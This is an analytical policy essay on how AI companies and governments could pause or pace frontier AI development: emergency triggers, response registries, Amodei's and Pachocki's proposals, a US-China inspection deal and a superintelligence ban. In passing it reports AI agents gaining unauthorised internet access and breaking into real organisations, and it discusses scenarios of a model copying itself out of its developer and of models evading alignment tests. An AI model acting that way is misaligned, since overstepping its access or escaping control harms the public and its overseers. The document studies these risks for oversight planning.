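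A planner also has to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a training run for half an hour causes a loss of 1 unit, and that an escape nobody stopped would cause a loss of 5,000. The short stop is worthwhile if more than one alert in 5,000 is real. A two-week pause lasts 672 times as long, so at the same rate it is worthwhile only if the chance of an escape is above about 13%. Staff should therefore be free to stop a run on weak evidence while they investigate, but a company can reasonably want much more evidence before it stops for weeks.

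### Emergencies that no company can handle alone

RAND argues that governments must develop the tools for handling a crisis long before it arrives, and it has simulated such crises in exercises. In one, called Robot Insurgency, participants played the American president's security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, criminals or an uncontrolled AI system was responsible, and their choices depended heavily on the answer. RAND concluded that officials need to have several capabilities ready beforehand, including experts who can quickly trace an attack, ways to disable AI systems, and secure lines of communication. Such exercises are better at revealing missing capabilities than at predicting what a real president would do.

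*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar weakness in AI companies' own safety policies. These policies set clear internal triggers, name the decision-makers, and commit the company to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, but they include little about what cloud companies, power companies, hospitals and governments should do if prevention fails. Even very reliable prevention will fail if people depend on it often enough. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous events, the chance that at least one of 100 such events gets through is about 63%.

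Other dangerous fields have arrangements for emergencies. Countries use a common scale to classify nuclear accidents, so foreign officials can tell at once how serious one is. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical industry brings that industry's companies together to share information.

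Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would write a list of emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself further. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for every emergency, giving the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, and the money and staff they had set aside. The authority keeping the registry would then look for gaps and conflicts and test the plans in drills.

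A developer might plan to respond to an escaped model by asking its cloud provider to cut off the computers the model is using, while the provider plans to wait for a court order before doing so. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but together they would leave the model running. The registry would reveal the conflict before an emergency.

Companies have reasons not to file such plans. Preparing for emergencies costs them money, while most of the benefit goes to others. A published threshold also limits their freedom to decide later, and a false alarm could embarrass them. Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with access to public computing power, government contracts or lighter regulation. Companies would also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

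Without enforcement, a company could file a plan that it did not intend to carry out or could not carry out. Officials could also mistake a full registry for readiness, and the companies or the bureaucracy could capture the panel that chooses the scenarios. Mengesha accepts these dangers but argues for starting with an imperfect system now rather than waiting for a perfect one, and says countries can start separately as long as their procedures are compatible. This argument is persuasive for a registry that costs little to run, though nobody has tried one for AI. The bonds matter more than Mengesha suggests when he writes that transparency without legal commitment may be enough, because a company can publish a plan and later withdraw it.

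Governments have parts of an emergency plan for AI. The European Union can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. China added AI security to its national emergency plan in 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government told officials to add AI to their existing instructions for cyber incidents. California's emergency office receives reports from developers. The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel but have published no threshold for using it. None of these arrangements appears to combine a public trigger for loss of control with a rehearsed response. When American officials wanted to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, they used export controls, which were designed to keep technology away from foreigners.

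### Dropped pledges and improvised pauses

Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

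A reasonable argument for the change is that careless companies will set the pace if only careful ones stop. In the 2013 race model, a leader that commits to complete safety loses to a rival that has made no such promise. But the new condition suspends the pledge when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. It also depends on a comparison with rivals' internal models, which Anthropic cannot see.

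Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work later that year.

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | Was there a trigger beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Yes, in its safety framework |
| August, OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach and the new security work that followed | No public one |
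| Summer, Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | The discovery that its models had broken into real organisations | No public one |
| 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | An alert for stopping one run, but no public rule for so wide a pause |
| November to January, Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | A decision to improve security and alignment first | No |

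OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's August pauses. The first came closest to following a plan made in advance, because OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards during development of a model at the Critical level. The others were largely improvised.

Improvised pauses still have some value. Anthropic stopped work after dropping its pledge, so a company can pause without having promised to. But OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how long to pause, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether that was long enough. Rivals also could not plan around the pauses. If a competitor had known in July what OpenAI would do after a serious breach, it could have agreed to do the same.

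### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that Congress write such rules into law. Stanton (2026) quotes his main points in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the full list, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
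2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models. Following a defined procedure, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later ones for about 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
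5. Safety standards would rise with capability. Officials could stop the training or use of a model that reached a certain level without meeting the matching standard.

The fifth principle resembles a complete plan because it has a trigger (the capability level), officials with the authority to act, and a condition for resuming (meeting the standard). Congress or an agency would still have to choose the levels, and it would be hard to write standards for dangers that nobody can yet measure.

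The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build its successor without human involvement. It would give human researchers time to study each model before that model helped to make the next. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if it did no work on the next model during the wait.

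| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait slows progress most when AI has made research very fast. It does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a company might respond by making larger jumps. Researchers would also keep working with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests.

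Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It applies to models that advance the frontier, though the company can still use them for safety and security research during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

The company also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Stanton quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and planned to move more than 100 others. Mynavi News also reports that the company will postpone the training again if its safeguards are not good enough by January. Anthropic has not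 published the test the safeguards must pass.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a two-month lead, six weeks would use up about 70% of it, though the research that continued would recover some of that loss.

### Is pacing too weak, or too strong?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months,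 which could matter a great deal if researchers used the time well.

But extra time helps only if people can recognise a dangerous model when they study it. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits would still let progress accelerate dramatically. This is the strongest criticism of the plan. An agency could address part of it by using its power to extend the wait until researchers had passed some test of understanding, but Amodei has not proposed such a test.

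Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the AI. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out. An official who can block a company's internal research could use that power to punish a political opponent. Amodei's defined procedure is a partial answer to this risk, and a right of appeal to the courts would be a better one. But the same official may be the only person able to stop a reckless company, so lawmakers have to restrain the power without making it too slow to use.

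Amodei responds to the objection about China by arguing that the United States should also block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, protect model weights and crack down on distillation. These measures could keep American companies ahead while they slow down. But every measure would have to work well, because a rival that stole a model would gain the benefit of years of training at once.

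A company's voluntary steps also do little to restrain its domestic competitors. Google, for example, released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei says that one company's defection could endanger the public, and treats this as the reason for a law.

Many people doubt that he wants the law he describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block a model only for imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Such warnings protect companies from investor lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of bad faith, but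 Anthropic did tell investors not to count on a slowdown.

Suspicion had started earlier. In June, two senior Anthropic staff called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw the warnings as a business strategy. In November, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. His position may be compatible with theirs if he objects only to an American pause that China does not join. thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

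Bullock suggests a good test of Anthropic's motives: legislators could write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether the company supports it. They may soon have the chance, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any such bill, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

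### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would limit how far companies can advance their models, whereas waiting periods limit how often they can do so. The common limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass it until they reached a milestone, such as developing a successor to the software that monitors models' written reasoning. The industry would then set the next limit.

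Suppose a model reads some code and assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three tokens that actually come next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. Raising *e* to this power gives the perplexity, about 2.15. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

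Pachocki expects the next new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.7, or a perplexity of 2. According to The Free Press Journal, he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he expects current alignment checks to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. A limit would have to be in place before then.

An agreed perplexity would help companies cooperate by giving them a definite line, and each could see whether the others had crossed it. Mengesha cites experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people had to contribute money to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold for disaster lay. Nobody knows where it lies for AI either, and the comparison is imperfect because a company could still believe that the real danger was well beyond the agreed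 line.

Perplexity has serious faults as a safety metric, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* lists them: developers train and test on different data, perplexity does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed the nearly three years of progress between them.

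Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 100 bytes of code into 25 tokens and averages 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 20 tokens and averages 1.0. The second looks worse, but both total 20 for the same code. Dividing the total by the number of bytes solves this problem. Microsoft avoided it by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own data with the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An industry standard would need test data that every company could use but nobody could train on.

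Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around when she discussed OpenAI's disclosure. One of her colleagues at METR thought it was better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. These are good reasons to publish perplexity and to use it as one trigger among several.

Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) notes that Pachocki gave no first limit or starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* adds that he did not explain how the milestone would be measured or who would verify it. His proposal therefore has a kind of trigger and the outline of a condition for resuming, but nobody to monitor it and nobody with authority over it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s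 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants companies to discuss the proposal under the White House Accord. That gives them a forum, but no way to penalise a company that breaks the rules.

It is hard to judge whether a limit would serve OpenAI's own interest. A limit would let slower companies catch up, but if it were just beyond OpenAI's best model, the company would keep its lead until the others got there. An outside body should therefore decide where to set the limit.

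### A deal between the United States and China

Plan A, an agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, would extend restraint to the two leading countries. Each would make its research fully transparent, giving up the chance of a secret lead in return for evidence that the other was not building one.

Inspectors would have to check what happens inside declared data centres and search for hidden ones. In a declared data centre, they could count the chips and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. They could also require the operator to record its computing in segments, and then rerun some of the segments themselves to see whether the results match. If 20 of 1,000 segments were false and inspectors reran 100 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false one.

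Hidden data centres are harder to rule out, since about a million chips might stay untraced even with better records. But a small hidden site would train models slowly. If a frontier training run needs a million chips for three months, a site with 100,000 chips would need two and a half years, which would give spies and informants time to find it.

Total research transparency would also help the cheat, because the staff of a hidden site could use the best published methods to train a powerful model with fewer chips. The two governments would have to limit research into more efficient training, keep some of it secret, or reduce the number of untraced chips until even an efficient hidden site was too small to matter.

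The deal would also need an agreed response to cheating. If the only punishment were to abandon the agreement and race, a government might ignore a small violation to keep the agreement in place. Graded responses would be more believable. For example, inspectors could demand a visit within days, and if they did not get one, the other country could suspend its own limits in proportion. Each government should rehearse these responses, since a technical fault in a data centre could easily look like a violation.

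The most obvious objection to Plan A is that the United States and China are hostile to each other. Presidents Trump and Xi have not agreed on any limits to AI development, and Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping American controls on chips. China may refuse limits that would make an American advantage permanent. Supporters can reply that rivals have accepted inspections when they feared an accident more than they valued a lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. But missiles are much easier to count than improvements to an algorithm.

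### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think that pacing is the wrong aim. Sanders compared the industry to a car racing towards a cliff and said, "You hit the brakes." In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until the United States had comprehensive federal regulations, according to Common Dreams.

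A ban avoids some of the weaknesses of Amodei's proposal. Companies could not get approval for one model after another until they built one that was uncontrollable, and a regulator would have less room to bargain with them. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can judge a model's future dangers, a clear ban is safer than judging models one by one.

Officials would still have to decide which systems the ban covered. Current models already surpass people at some intellectual tasks and do badly at others, so the law would need either a list of tests or a limit on the computing power used in training. A computing limit would be easy to check but would become too loose as methods improved. A list of tests would tempt companies to train models that scored just below the threshold. The temporary pause has a clearer trigger, since it would begin when the law took effect. But its end depends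 on a political condition, so a deadlocked Congress could make it permanent without voting to do so.

An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, and could drive some of the work into secrecy. Supporters can answer that a country that has stopped its own companies is better placed to ask others to stop. That argument would be more convincing if the bill came with a verification plan like the one Plan A needs. The bill would also have to survive a likely veto.
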